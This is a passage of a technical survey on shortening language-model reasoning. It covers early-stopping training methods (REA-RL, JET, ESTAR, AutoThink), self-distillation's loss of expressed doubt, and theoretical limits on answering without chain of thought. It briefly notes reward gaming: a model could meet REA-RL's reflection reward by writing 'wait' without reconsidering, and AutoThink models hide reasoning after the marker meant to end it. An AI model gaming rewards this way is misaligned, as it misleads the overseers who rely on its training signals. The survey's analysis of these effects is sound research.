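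Liu and Wang did much better with a small network that reads the model's internal activations and predicts whether the answer has settled. On MATH-500, it saved 17.2% of the tokens and lost one point of accuracy. They did not test it on AIME, which had too few problems to train it. Among the GPQA questions that the model had answered correctly with its full reasoning, the network stopped the reasoning later than necessary on 63.6%, and so early on about 15% that the answer became wrong.

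Kang and colleagues' stopping rule uses two small models. One uses the problem to set a limit of one or three candidate answers, and the other detects candidates as Qwen3-8B reasons. The rule cut tokens by 24.5% and lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 81.8%, with the largest drop on AIME 2025, from 70.8% to 65.8%. Always stopping at the first candidate cut tokens by 29.9% and lowered average accuracy by 3.8 points. With other settings, the rule could cut tokens by 12% with a one-point drop in accuracy, or by 40.7% with a drop of about eight points.

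These losses differ from the estimates based on finished traces. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B's first answers had been only 0.4 points less accurate than its final ones, but stopping at the first detected answer lowered accuracy by 4.2 points. The detector reads one sentence at a time, so it probably mistakes some intermediate results for answers. On MATH500, the loss was 3.0 points, smaller than the estimated 5.2. Counting reflections in finished traces therefore gives only a rough estimate of how much accuracy a user would lose without them, and it doesn't show in advance which traces contain a correction.

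More recent work has not made it much easier to decide where to stop a trace. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cut traces at random positions and sampled eight answers at each. Accuracy sometimes fell later in a trace by more than chance would explain, so further reasoning may replace a right answer with a wrong one. Some models also kept reasoning in the answer after a forced stop, and some correct early answers had weaker supporting reasoning. *TERMINATOR* (2026), which presents another stopping method, found no sharp transition to redundant reasoning on AIME 2025 or GPQA, and notes that on harder problems a model may need to keep reasoning after an answer first appears so that it can correct itself.

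Checking whether to stop also uses tokens. DEER, one of the methods that Min and colleagues tested, prompts the model for trial answers during the reasoning, and on GPQA it made one model generate more than four times as many tokens as without early stopping. Their own method prompts for a trial answer only when the reasoning starts to repeat itself. It reduced token use by 26.2% on average with no overall loss of accuracy, but one model's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 72.3% on a set of olympiad problems.

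### How REA-RL trains a model to stop

A model that has learned when to stop doesn't need these checks. The obvious way to teach this is to reward brevity, but *REA-RL* (Deng, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) found that this removed useful reflection. The researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B using GRPO with rewards for accuracy and short responses. On GSM8K, the easiest of their five test sets, the model had used a word such as "wait" or "but" about once every 105 tokens. After training, it used one every 814 tokens, and its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 86.0%. On AIME 2024, it kept most of its reflection and lost no accuracy. Accuracy suffered on easy problems, where the model could usually earn the reward without checking its work.

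REA-RL adds shortened versions of the model's own traces to the training group:

1. The model in training writes four responses to a problem.
2. A separate reflection model reads each response in chunks and labels those that contain the correct answer, without seeing the answer key. Software deletes the reasoning after the first of these chunks.
3. The model in training completes each shortened trace with a final answer.
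4. GRPO scores the original and shortened responses as one group.

Deng and colleagues cut each trace at the first *correct* answer, so any correction that produced it stays in the trace. If a shortened trace leads to a wrong answer, they discard it and keep the original. The reflection model has 7 billion parameters and was trained on labels from a 32-billion-parameter model, which was too slow to use throughout training.

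A right answer earns 1 point for accuracy plus a length reward of

R_len = 1 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

where the shortest and longest responses are those in the group. A wrong answer earns neither. Suppose the group ranges from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, and the model solves the problem in 3,000 tokens, of which the last 1,000 are reflection. The original earns 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and the version shortened to 2,000 tokens earns 1.75. If the group's mean is 1.5 and its standard deviation is 0.25, their advantages are 0 and +1.

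Basic GRPO can't single out the unnecessary reflection in a response, but pairing each response with its shortened version largely solves this. The two versions share their first 2,000 tokens. Deng and colleagues describe the effect as giving every token the average of the two advantages, 0.5 here, then subtracting 0.5 for the deleted reflection and adding 0.5 for the quick ending. The update therefore favours stopping over continuing at the point where the two versions diverge.

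The last part of the reward protects reflection:

R_reflect = min(0, D / D₀.₂ − 1)

D is the number of reflective words ("wait", "alternatively", "check" and "but") per token, and D₀.₂ is the value that a fifth of the training data falls below. A response with half that density loses 0.5 points, and one with no reflective words loses 1. The model gains nothing by adding reflective words beyond D₀.₂. Because the formula only counts words, a model could satisfy it by writing "wait" without reconsidering anything.

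These are the results with a limit of 16,000 tokens per problem:

| Training | Average accuracy | Tokens, relative to no training | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 100% | 91.7% | 48.3% |
| GRPO for accuracy only | 81.2% | 102% | 92.9% | 50.4% |
| With a length reward | 76.9% | 57% | 86.0% | 50.0% |
| With a length reward and shortened traces | 79.5% | 52% | 89.2% | 47.9% |
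| With length and reflection rewards | 82.1% | 72% | 92.7% | 54.6% |
| With all three | 80.7% | 64% | 90.0% | 51.3% |

In the third and fourth rows, Deng and colleagues used an earlier length reward that gave wrong answers up to 0.5 points for being short, so the last two rows also benefit from removing it. Their headline result, 36% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy, comes from combining all three parts, but the combination scores half a point less than GRPO trained for accuracy alone. Leaving out the shortened traces gives the best accuracy in the table and still saves 28% of the tokens. It also cuts training time on three GPUs from 120 hours to 80.

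Kang and colleagues' results might suggest that training on shortened traces makes first answers worse in models learning to reason from them. The results may not apply to Deng and colleagues' model, which had already learned from full traces before it trained on shortened ones. ReflectMT's two stages follow the same order.

### JET cuts at many points

*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces JET, a method that doesn't use a reflection model. During training, JET cuts each trace at a series of preset positions. At each cut, it inserts a sentence saying that the model has enough information, and the model answers. Reinforcement learning then uses both the full and the shortened traces. Among correct answers to a problem, the shortest earns the largest length reward and the longest still earns a small one. Wrong answers earn none.

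The cuts are necessary because a length reward has little to reinforce without short traces, and reasoning models almost never produce those by themselves. In 500 attempts at one maths problem, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B hardly ever used fewer than 1,000 tokens.

Han and colleagues first tested how much of a trace the same model needs on MATH500. It kept over 90% of its right answers with the first three quarters of its reasoning, about 75% with the first half, and nearly 50% with the first quarter. They conclude that later steps contribute little. But a fixed cut would be a poor stopping rule, because even stopping at three quarters loses up to a tenth of the right answers on a fairly easy test and saves only a quarter of the tokens. JET needs only some of the shortened traces to lead to the right answer, because the reward favours short traces only when the answer is right.

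Training with JET raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average score on five maths tests from 74.5% to 75.2% and shortened its responses by an average of 26.3% across the tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the same algorithm reached 76.0% but shortened responses by only 7.2%. Another method, Laser-DE, shortened them by an average of just 12.3%, partly because it doubled the length of very short responses on GSM8K. On the other four tests, it used fewer tokens than JET and was more accurate on three, though JET scored one point higher on AIME 2024.

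### ESTAR proposes its own stopping points

*ESTAR* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write a special stop token while it reasons. For a supervised stage, the researchers interrupted Qwen3-8B's traces after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. They inserted the token where that answer matched the full trace's answer, using at most the first five such points in each trace.

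During reinforcement learning, software makes the model answer at every stopping point it proposes and cuts the trace at the first one where the answer is correct. Accuracy makes up half of the reward, and correct format and early stopping make up a quarter each. After training, there is no answer key, so a separate classifier uses the token probabilities to determine whether the model stops at each proposed point or keeps reasoning.

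Across four test sets (two of medical questions, MATH500 and AIME 2025), average response length fell from 4,799 tokens to 1,290, while accuracy was 74.2%, compared with 74.9% for a model trained with ordinary GRPO. Part of this reduction is doubtful, because Wang and colleagues generated the examples for the supervised stage from MATH500, one of their test sets. Where the model had got a problem wrong, they gave it the correct answer as a hint. MATH500 responses shrank from 3,962 tokens to 635. The reduction is still large without MATH500, with the average falling from 5,079 tokens to 1,509 and accuracy from 68.6% to 67.7%.

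The size of the saving also depends on the baseline. On AIME 2025, ESTAR, GRPO and the original Qwen3-8B, before any training, all scored 70%, using 3,788, 9,871 and 6,123 tokens respectively. ESTAR therefore used 62% fewer tokens than GRPO but 38% fewer than the original model.

### Learning when to skip the reasoning

A model could also decide at the start whether a problem needs any reasoning. *Learning When to Think* (Tu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that adding an ellipsis at the start of the reasoning made models in the DeepSeek-R1 family sometimes end it immediately and answer. Without further training, the models did this about as often on hard problems as on easy ones.

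Their training method, AutoThink, gives 2 points for a right answer without reasoning and 1 point for a right answer with it. A wrong answer gets −1 without reasoning and 0 with it. If the model is right with probability p when it answers directly and q when it reasons, the average rewards are 3p − 1 and q. Skipping therefore pays when

p > (1 + q) / 3

If reasoning solves a problem 80% of the time, the reward favours skipping it once direct answers succeed more than 60% of the time, so the model can lose up to 20 points of accuracy on that problem in exchange for shorter answers. If reasoning succeeds only 20% of the time, the reward favours direct answers only when they succeed more than 40% of the time, which encourages the model to reason on hard problems.

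With this reward alone, the model soon reasoned about every problem. When Tu and colleagues added a bonus for brevity, it stopped reasoning altogether. They solved this by training in three stages. The first reduces the reward for whichever mode makes up more than half of a batch, the second removes this adjustment, and the third favours short, correct answers.

To see how difficulty affected the choice to skip reasoning, they sorted MATH500 problems into eight levels by how often the original model solved them. After training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model skipped reasoning less often as problems got harder. It answered correctly 90.1% of the time when it skipped, using 1,592 tokens, and 56.4% when it reasoned, using 5,090. Its overall averages of 84.0% and 2,195 tokens imply that it skipped reasoning in about 82% of responses. Because the model reasoned more often on harder problems, the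 gap in accuracy doesn't mean that reasoning did harm.

A response of 1,592 tokens is too long to count as a direct answer. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the model may move its reasoning into the answer, after the marker that is supposed to end the reasoning. The clearest sign of this is on AIME 2024, where the trained model still wrote an average of 8,668 tokens when forced to skip reasoning, and solved 32.7% of the problems. Before training, the model wrote an average of 5,793 tokens when prompted to skip, and solved 15.8%. Much of the apparent improvement in answering without reasoning probably comes from reasoning within the answer.

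### Savings on easy and hard problems

REA-RL, JET and AutoThink all have results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which makes them easier to compare. Their starting scores still differ, partly because they allowed different maximum lengths. ESTAR used Qwen3-8B and a later AIME, and its "before" figures are for GRPO. Each cell gives the result before and after:

| Method | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 tokens | AIME accuracy | AIME tokens |
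|---|---|---|---|---|
| REA-RL, all three parts | 92.0%, 91.0% | 3,893, 2,366 | 48.3%, 51.3% | 10,460, 8,482 |
| JET | 92.0%, 91.2% | 2,918, 2,091 | 51.3%, 54.0% | 9,812, 7,981 |
| AutoThink | 92.3%, 91.2% | 3,928, 2,146 | 52.7%, 54.8% | 13,563, 8,051 |
| ESTAR | 94.0%, 93.8% | 3,962, 635 | 70.0%, 70.0% | 9,871, 3,788 |

Every method saves a smaller share of the tokens on AIME than on MATH500, with REA-RL's saving dropping from 39% to 19%. None of the methods loses accuracy on AIME, but that doesn't show that stopping early helps with hard problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning brought JET's starting model to 53.3% and REA-RL's to 50.4%, which accounts for most of both methods' gains. Each AIME exam also has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.

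The trained models still reason at length when a problem requires it. ESTAR uses the fewest tokens of these models on AIME, at 3,788, but that is still about six times what it uses on MATH500. When Wang and colleagues tested a version that skipped reasoning entirely, it used 1,513 tokens on AIME and solved 26.7% of the problems instead of 70%.

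## Experiments in which removing expressed doubt damaged reasoning

SDPO trains a model to match a copy of itself that has seen feedback or a solution. In chemistry, this made answers shorter and more accurate. When Kim, Luo and colleagues applied it to mathematics in March 2026, answers also got shorter, but they became less accurate. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* attributes the drop in accuracy to the disappearance of words that express doubt, such as "wait" and "maybe".

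### What a teacher writes when it has seen the solution

Kim and colleagues took 100 maths problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solves between an eighth and half of the time. They had the model answer each one with different information in its prompt, and counted how often it used ten doubt words: wait, hmm, perhaps, maybe, actually, alternatively, seems, might, likely and check.

| In the prompt besides the problem | Average score | Tokens | Doubt words |
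|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A solution without its reasoning | 0.78 | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer the model wrote earlier with the full solution in view | 0.95 | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution, including its reasoning | 0.98 | 1,873 | 8.8 |

With the full solution, the model's text was a seventh as long. It also had fewer doubt words for its length, about 5 per 1,000 tokens instead of 14. Kim and colleagues explain this with a quantity called conditional mutual information:

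I(y\*; c | x) = H(y\* | x) − H(y\* | x, c)

Here x is the problem, c the extra information, y\* an ideal correct response and H the uncertainty about that response. The more c reveals, the less uncertainty remains. The model's wording reflected a real change in its predictions, since the average entropy of its next-token probabilities fell from 0.385 to 0.218.

In one problem, the model must count the ways to place eight rooks on a 9×9 board so that all are on one colour and none attacks another. When it isn't given the solution, it considers inclusion–exclusion and recursion before finding that the white squares split into a 5×5 block and a 4×4 block. When it is given the solution, it goes directly to the blocks. Both responses arrive at 40,320. A student trained to imitate the second response learns to commit to a method as the teacher did, but the teacher had the solution when it chose.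 The student has no solution to a new problem, and its training text contained no examples of recovering from a bad choice.

Asking the teacher to include as much uncertainty as possible helped only a little. Its responses grew to an average of 3,098 tokens and 31.4 doubt words, but students trained on its predictions still got much worse.

### Correct training answers and worse results

Kim and colleagues tested whether this style does harm by fine-tuning the same model on 800 of its own answers. The model wrote one set on its own and the other with the full solution in its prompt. Every answer in both sets was correct.

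| Test | Before training | Trained on unaided answers | Trained on solution-guided answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 54.79% | 51.04% | 20.21% |
| AIME25 | 37.92% | 40.00% | 12.71% |
| AMC23 | 89.06% | 87.66% | 57.03% |
| MATH500 | 92.19% | 90.93% | 65.52% |

The unaided answers averaged about 12,000 tokens and the guided ones about 2,000. The guided answers therefore lacked much more than doubt words, so this experiment can't separate the effect of removing doubt from the effect of removing intermediate steps.

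A companion study by most of the same team, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, comes closer to isolating the effect of removing doubt, because it did not show the models a solution. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) told each model to proceed without expressing uncertainty, kept 800 correct answers and fine-tuned the model on them. All five models got worse on AIME24. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model fell from 80.0% to 43.3%, or from 24 problems to 13, and a related 7-billion-parameter model fell from 50.0% to 30.0%. The other three, which had no special training in long reasoning, started with four or five correct answers and got two to four fewer right after training. The instruction may have removed some checking as well as the expressions of doubt.

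In the companion study, researchers also added doubt to failed reasoning. They cut off wrong attempts by two Qwen3 base models between 20% and 90% of the way through, inserted a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" and let the model continue. About 15% of the attempts then reached the right answer, although the phrase gave no hint of what was wrong. Restarting without the phrase also corrected some attempts, but almost none of those cut at 90%. In the opposite test, blocking doubt words while two reasoning models worked lowered their performance by around 10%. The models sometimes expressed doubt in other words instead.

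When four reasoning models went back over a step on suspicion alone, GPT-5 judged the path to be wrong in only 24.4% of cases on average. Most of these doubts were therefore false alarms, which fits the finding that most reflection merely confirms an answer. Kim and colleagues argue that false alarms are worth tolerating because many errors produce no visible contradiction, so only doubt would prompt the model to look for them.

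They also offer a proof that occasional doubt is enough. Suppose each expression of doubt reduces uncertainty about the answer by at least δ, and the model produces one with probability at least ρ at every step. The expected number of steps needed to bring uncertainty down from H₀ to η is then at most

(H₀ − η) / (ρδ)

The proof assumes that doubt is informative and that no other step increases uncertainty. These are strong assumptions about a model whose own reasoning can lead it to a wrong answer, so the argument depends on the experiments.

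### SDPO and GRPO on unseen mathematics

The original paper also compared SDPO with GRPO on DAPO-Math-17k, a set of about 14,000 varied maths problems, and tested the models on competition problems outside that set. GRPO raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy from 54.7% to 56.0% on AIME24 and from 89.3% to 91.1% on AMC23. After SDPO with the full solution, the model lost about 40% of its accuracy on AIME24 and about 15% on AMC23. On AIME24, the loss was 45.9% for Qwen3-1.7B and 12.1% for Qwen3-8B, both with thinking switched on. Removing the reasoning from the teacher's solution reduced the losses but did not eliminate them.

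SDPO discourages tokens to which the teacher assigns a lower probability than the student does. The divergence between the two was above average for every doubt word, ranging from 1.9 times the average for one form of "wait" to 6.8 times for "Hmm" at the start of a sentence. GPT-5.4 counted an average of 21.4 expressions of doubt per response from the original model, 24.4 after GRPO and 9.2 after SDPO.

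In one example, an AIME24 problem asks how many ways there are to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the numbers formed by the rows add up to 999 and those formed by the columns add up to 99. The SDPO model works out that the two digits in each column must sum to 9, multiplies 10 × 10 × 10 and answers 1,000, without ever applying the condition that the columns add up to 99. The GRPO model applies it, finds that the top row's digits must sum to 8, and after several rounds of checking gives the right answer, 45. The SDPO response contains no hesitation that might point a reader to the mistake. Kim and colleagues warn that this kind of training may lead models to give wrong answers confidently.

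The paper tests whether losing doubt causes the damage by running GRPO with one change. Whenever the model wrote one of the ten doubt words, the change replaced that token's advantage A with min(A, −0.5), which discouraged the word even in a correct answer. Responses got shorter and accuracy fell, though by less than with SDPO. This is the paper's best evidence of cause and effect, because it involves neither a teacher nor a solution. A control that penalised ten neutral words of similar frequency would make it stronger, since a constant penalty on common words might disrupt reasoning whatever the words mean.

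In the main experiments, the teacher stayed fixed at the model's initial weights. When it slowly followed the student instead, responses shortened more sharply and accuracy fell further. Kim and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a more confident student makes the teacher more confident. In coding, however, Hübotter and colleagues had found that a slowly changing teacher did slightly better than a frozen one.

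### Why SDPO gained in chemistry and coding

SDPO also removed expressed doubt in chemistry and coding, but there it beat GRPO. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to task coverage, the range of problems the model has to handle. A model that has practised one type of problem hundreds of times has little need to compare approaches. The 2,400 chemistry questions belong to six types, such as balancing a reaction or calculating a molecular weight, and the test questions come from the same six. The coding experiment used the same 131 problems for training and testing.

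They tested the idea by training Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 maths problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high training scores while making responses as much as eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind GRPO even on the training problems. On new problems from AIME24 and MATH500, GRPO's scores rose with the number of training problems. SDPO lowered scores most when trained on the fewest problems, and even with all 512, the model scored lower than it had before training.

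Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, checked the coding result by training on half of the problems and testing on the other half. On the unseen half, GRPO gained 3.7 points with Qwen3-8B, 4.9 with Qwen3-14B and 2.6 with Olmo-3-7B, while SDPO lost 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9. SDPO still improved results on the training problems, where Qwen3-8B gained 18.4 points on test cases that the researchers had held back.

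The science results followed the same pattern. Training Qwen3-8B with SDPO on one science subject lowered its average accuracy in the other subjects and tool use by 7.1 to 16.6 points, whereas GRPO raised it by 0.9 to 1.6. In the training subject itself, SDPO clearly beat GRPO only in chemistry, by 77.7% to 68.9%. This is good evidence for the prediction about coverage. But Adhinarta and colleagues didn't measure doubt in these experiments, and they attribute the coding result to overfitting, because SDPO produced fewer distinct solutions to each problem than GRPO.

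### Other explanations for the damage

Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, trained five reasoning models with on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), in which the teacher is given a worked solution. Average accuracy on three maths competitions fell for all five. Qwen3-1.7B fell the most, from 37.2% to 30.8%. With the larger Qwen3-8B as teacher, the same student rose to 39.2% when the teacher was not given the solution but fell to 35.0% when it was, so the solution in the prompt caused at least part of the drop.

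The damage also depended on how long the models could reason. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as the originals or better. With a limit of 32,000 to 38,000, the originals benefited from further thinking, and the trained models matched them or fell behind. A test with a tight token limit could therefore miss the problem.

These models expressed doubt slightly less often. Backtracking words such as "wait" fell from 6.45 to 6.29 per 1,000 tokens, and checking words fell from 1.63 to 1.35. Kaur and colleagues say they have not established that the decline caused the loss of accuracy.

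*Diagnosing and Mitigating Thinking Collapse in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger reason for caution. OPSD lowered Qwen3-1.7B's doubt words from 10.3 to 7.9 per 1,000 tokens and its AIME25 accuracy from 38.1% to 33.9%. The researchers then removed the teacher's influence from the half of the tokens where the student was most uncertain. Doubt words recovered to 10.7, but accuracy stayed at 33.9%. Peng and colleagues suggest that the student now missed useful corrections at those points. That could explain why accuracy didn't improve, but not why it remained below the untrained model's, so OPSD must have harmed the model in some way other than by reducing its doubt words.

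One possible explanation for the lost accuracy is that students learn to rely on a solution they can't see. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) describes OPSD models that refer to a "reference solution" when their prompt contains none. These references became more frequent over 100 training steps, while accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then declined. In *Steering the Teacher*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that OPSD raised the share of Qwen3-4B responses citing an unseen solution from 13.6% to 66.7% and lowered accuracy from 59.4% to 52.5%. The frequency of doubt words hardly changed, from 13.7 per 1,000 tokens before training to 13.9 after. Lost doubt therefore can't fully explain the drop in accuracy, unless the doubt words had stopped leading to any real reconsideration.

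### Repairs

*Steering the Teacher* also proposes a remedy, ST-OPSD. While the teacher scores the student's text, ST-OPSD shifts the teacher's internal activations away from a direction associated with citing the solution and towards one associated with reconsidering. The method does not steer the student. Kaur and colleagues found a simpler way to avoid the damage: switching thinking off during OPSD training and back on afterwards.

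*Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SRPO, which uses GRPO for correct attempts and SDPO for failed ones if the teacher can be shown something useful, such as another attempt that succeeded. The rationale is that a correct attempt gains nothing from being pulled towards a different correct attempt. SRPO also gives less weight to tokens on which the teacher is unsure, because the teacher's predictions became more uncertain as SDPO training went on. This rising uncertainty is hard to reconcile with a feedback loop of growing confidence, though it was measured on chemistry rather than mathematics.

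*DualOPSD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adapts the teacher to the student after every step. To keep the teacher from losing what the solution adds, its target includes a fixed term for how seeing the solution changed the original model's predictions. Updating the teacher can evidently help if something, such as this term, preserves that information.

These are average accuracies. The standard method is SDPO for SRPO and OPSD for the others.

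| Repair and model | Tests | Before training | Standard method | With the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-OPSD, Qwen3-4B | maths | 59.4% | 52.5% | 61.1% |
| ST-OPSD, Qwen3-8B | maths | 65.3% | 58.9% | 66.1% |
| ST-OPSD, OLMo 7B | maths | 63.9% | 60.6% | 63.3% |
| Thinking off in training, Qwen3-4B | maths | 59.1% | 53.2% | 59.0% |
| SRPO, Qwen3-8B | science and tool use | 49.5% | 71.1% | 77.4% |
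| DualOPSD, Qwen3-8B with thinking off | maths | 18.9% | 26.7% | 42.4% |

For models that reason at length about mathematics, the repairs mostly restore what self-distillation took away. SRPO does better, and also beats GRPO, which scored 74.0%. But SRPO's tests used the same kinds of questions as its training, so they don't show whether it prevents the losses on unfamiliar problems.

Another option is to tell the teacher less. Kaur and colleagues found that a teacher with only the final answer did less harm at long token limits than one with a full solution, but brought smaller gains at short ones. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) likewise found that students learned less from a teacher that had only the answer. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of the field, nevertheless ranks the final answer as the riskiest thing to show a teacher, because the student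 has no way to reconstruct it. The review cites an experiment in which a critique that rewrote only the faulty steps of the student's reasoning beat a full reference solution by 5.27 points. The amount of information probably matters less than whether the student could have worked it out for itself.

### What this means for direct answers

All of these experiments left some reasoning in the answer. Even the solution-guided answers that did so much damage as training data were about 2,000 tokens long. A fully direct answer has no room to express doubt or act on it, so the results are a warning about problems where the model has to find its own approach. They are much weaker evidence about translation. Kim and colleagues' account also implies that a model can do without expressing doubt on narrow, familiar tasks.

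The experiments with thinking switched off come closest to direct answers, although the models could still write out their working. When Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way with SDPO, its accuracy on AMC23 rose from 67% to 73% and its responses became about half as long. On the harder AIME24, its accuracy fell from 25% to 23%.

OPSD seemed to do much better in this mode, but its original design pairs a student that has thinking off with a teacher that has it on. Adhinarta and colleagues found that this pairing raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on three maths competitions from 19.3% to 33.1%, and to 44.6% if the teacher never saw a solution. The Qwen3 students' responses also grew to 2.7 to 5.8 times their original length, and up to 69.9% of them contained a stray marker closing a block of reasoning that the student was not supposed to write. When the teacher had thinking off as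 well, accuracy was 19.5%, almost unchanged. DualOPSD's gains also came with longer responses, by an average of about 5,500 tokens across the three model sizes.

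## What theory and artificial tasks say a direct answer cannot compute

Self-distillation damaged mathematical reasoning even in models that could still write out thousands of tokens of working. A model that answers in one token makes only a single pass through its layers, so it should be unable to solve some problems however well it is trained. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, makes this limit more precise. But models also fail to learn some tasks that are well within that limit.

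### A series of swaps

Five cups stand in a row, A B C D E, and the task is to work out which cup is in a given place after a list of swaps. Swapping the first and second cups gives B A C D E. Swapping the second and third then gives B C A D E, and swapping the first and third gives A C B D E. The order matters, because making the same three swaps with the second and third cups first, then the first and second, then the first and third, gives B A C D E instead. A model therefore can't find the answer by counting how often each swap occurs.

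A model that can write out intermediate steps will record the arrangement after every instruction. Each new arrangement depends only on the previous one and the next instruction, so the same few layers can handle a list of any length. A model that can't write these steps can still work in parallel. Any two consecutive rearrangements are equivalent to a single one, so the model can merge eight instructions into four, then two, then one. Eight instructions take three rounds of merging, and a thousand take ten. Each round uses some of the model's layers, so a long enough list needs more layers than the model has.

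Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers on a version of this task with arbitrary rearrangements of five items. Models that answered directly were right about 20% of the time in most settings, which is chance. Models that wrote out each arrangement learned the task even with few layers. A third group was trained to predict the intermediate arrangements but could not use its own outputs as input, and it also failed to learn the task well. The written steps therefore helped by adding computation, not just by giving the models more to learn from.

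### The limits with and without written steps

The theory compares transformers with circuits of logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority-vote gates can solve when the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input length n. In the standard model, where numerical precision grows with log n, a transformer that answers directly can solve only problems in TC⁰.

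The five-cup problem is among the hardest in another class, NC¹. If NC¹ contains anything outside TC⁰, as most computer scientists expect, then no transformer of fixed depth can solve the cup problem directly for lists of every length. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the range of problems a transformer can solve changes with the number of steps it writes. The second row of the table includes a tighter result that Li and colleagues proved later.

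| Written steps, for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | any task that tracks a finite set of states, including the cups, but nothing that takes much more than n² time |
| Any polynomial in n | exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

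The positive results assume an idealised form of attention, in which each head divides its weight equally among the highest-scoring tokens and ignores the rest. They also assume small changes to how a transformer masks and normalises its inputs. The upper limits hold without these changes.

Li and colleagues showed that a transformer with fixed numerical precision can simulate any circuit of T gates by writing T tokens. Each token records the output of one gate, which the model computes by looking up the gate's inputs and combining them. Their proof allows different weights for each input length, whereas a real model uses the same weights for every length.

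They also explain why a very short chain of thought adds so little in theory. If each token is a 0 or a 1, there are 2ᵀ possible texts of T tokens. When T is log₂ n, there are only n possible texts, and a wide circuit can check them all at once and keep the one the model would have written.

A theorem from November 2026 avoids the unproved assumption about NC¹. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that

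CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)^(1+ε)) for r(n) ≥ n and any ε > 0

where CoT(r(n)) is the set of problems that transformers can solve with a number of written steps proportional to r(n). With r(n) = n and ε = 0.1, for example, there are problems that a transformer can solve by writing about n^1.1 tokens but not by writing about n. It can't solve those problems directly either, because a model that may write n tokens can do anything that a model writing none can do. The theorem doesn't identify an everyday problem of this kind, and its method of proof doesn't work for fewer than n steps.

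### How far a fixed number of layers reaches

These limits apply to inputs of unlimited length, but users ask about inputs of a particular length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that with suitable weights, a transformer with d layers can track any finite set of states over inputs of up to

2^((d − 9)/4) + 1

tokens. This gives about 54 instructions for a model with 32 layers and about 220,000 for one with 80. (The paper's introduction gives figures about twice as high, which don't match its formula.) A deep model could therefore, in principle, follow a very long series of swaps without writing anything.

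They also measured what small models learn in practice, using 100 million sequences of rearrangements of five items. The depth needed for 95% accuracy over n instructions closely followed

d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8

so doubling the length of the list required about five more layers. According to this fit, 6 layers can handle about 23 instructions and 24 layers about 310. Making the network wider helped much less. In six-layer models, doubling the width added only about seven instructions. These figures come from the best of several training runs at each size, so a typical run would do worse.

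### What the theorems leave open

Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) survey these results in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* and describe relating them to the behaviour of trained models as a central challenge. The theorems concern exact answers to every possible input, while a user may be satisfied if a model is right on most of the inputs that come up. The theorems also don't establish which ordinary tasks, such as translating a news report or finding a bug, need many dependent steps.

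A large model can also memorise answers. There are 120 ways to rearrange five cups, so there are about 1.7 million possible lists of three rearrangements, and a large model might be able to store the answers to all of them. No model could do this for lists of ten, because there are about 6 × 10²⁰ of them.

The theorems also don't show whether training will produce suitable weights where they exist. For example, multiplication belongs to TC⁰, as Li and colleagues point out, so circuits of fixed depth can multiply numbers of any length. Yet small transformers trained only on questions and answers usually fail to learn it.

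### Removing the working a few tokens at a time

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) introduced stepwise internalisation in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*. They first trained a model to write out its working in full, then deleted the working from the training examples bit by bit, starting from the left. For 12 × 34, with all numbers written backwards, the full working is "8 4 + 0 6 3", meaning 48 + 360, and the answer is "8 0 4". Once the 8 is deleted from the working, the model learns to begin at the 4, then at the plus sign, and so on until it gives only the answer.

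Each deletion changes the task abruptly, which made training unstable. Deng and colleagues therefore reset the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, after every deletion. In about 2% of cases they also deleted more than the schedule required, to give the model some practice at the next stage. Removing either measure worsened results on seven-digit multiplication, as did deleting from the right or deleting 16 tokens per pass through the data instead of 8.

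These are the results for GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters:

| Digits in each number | Full working | Trained on answers only | Stepwise internalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 29% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 1% | 95% |
| 7 | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| 9 | 100% | 0% | 99% |

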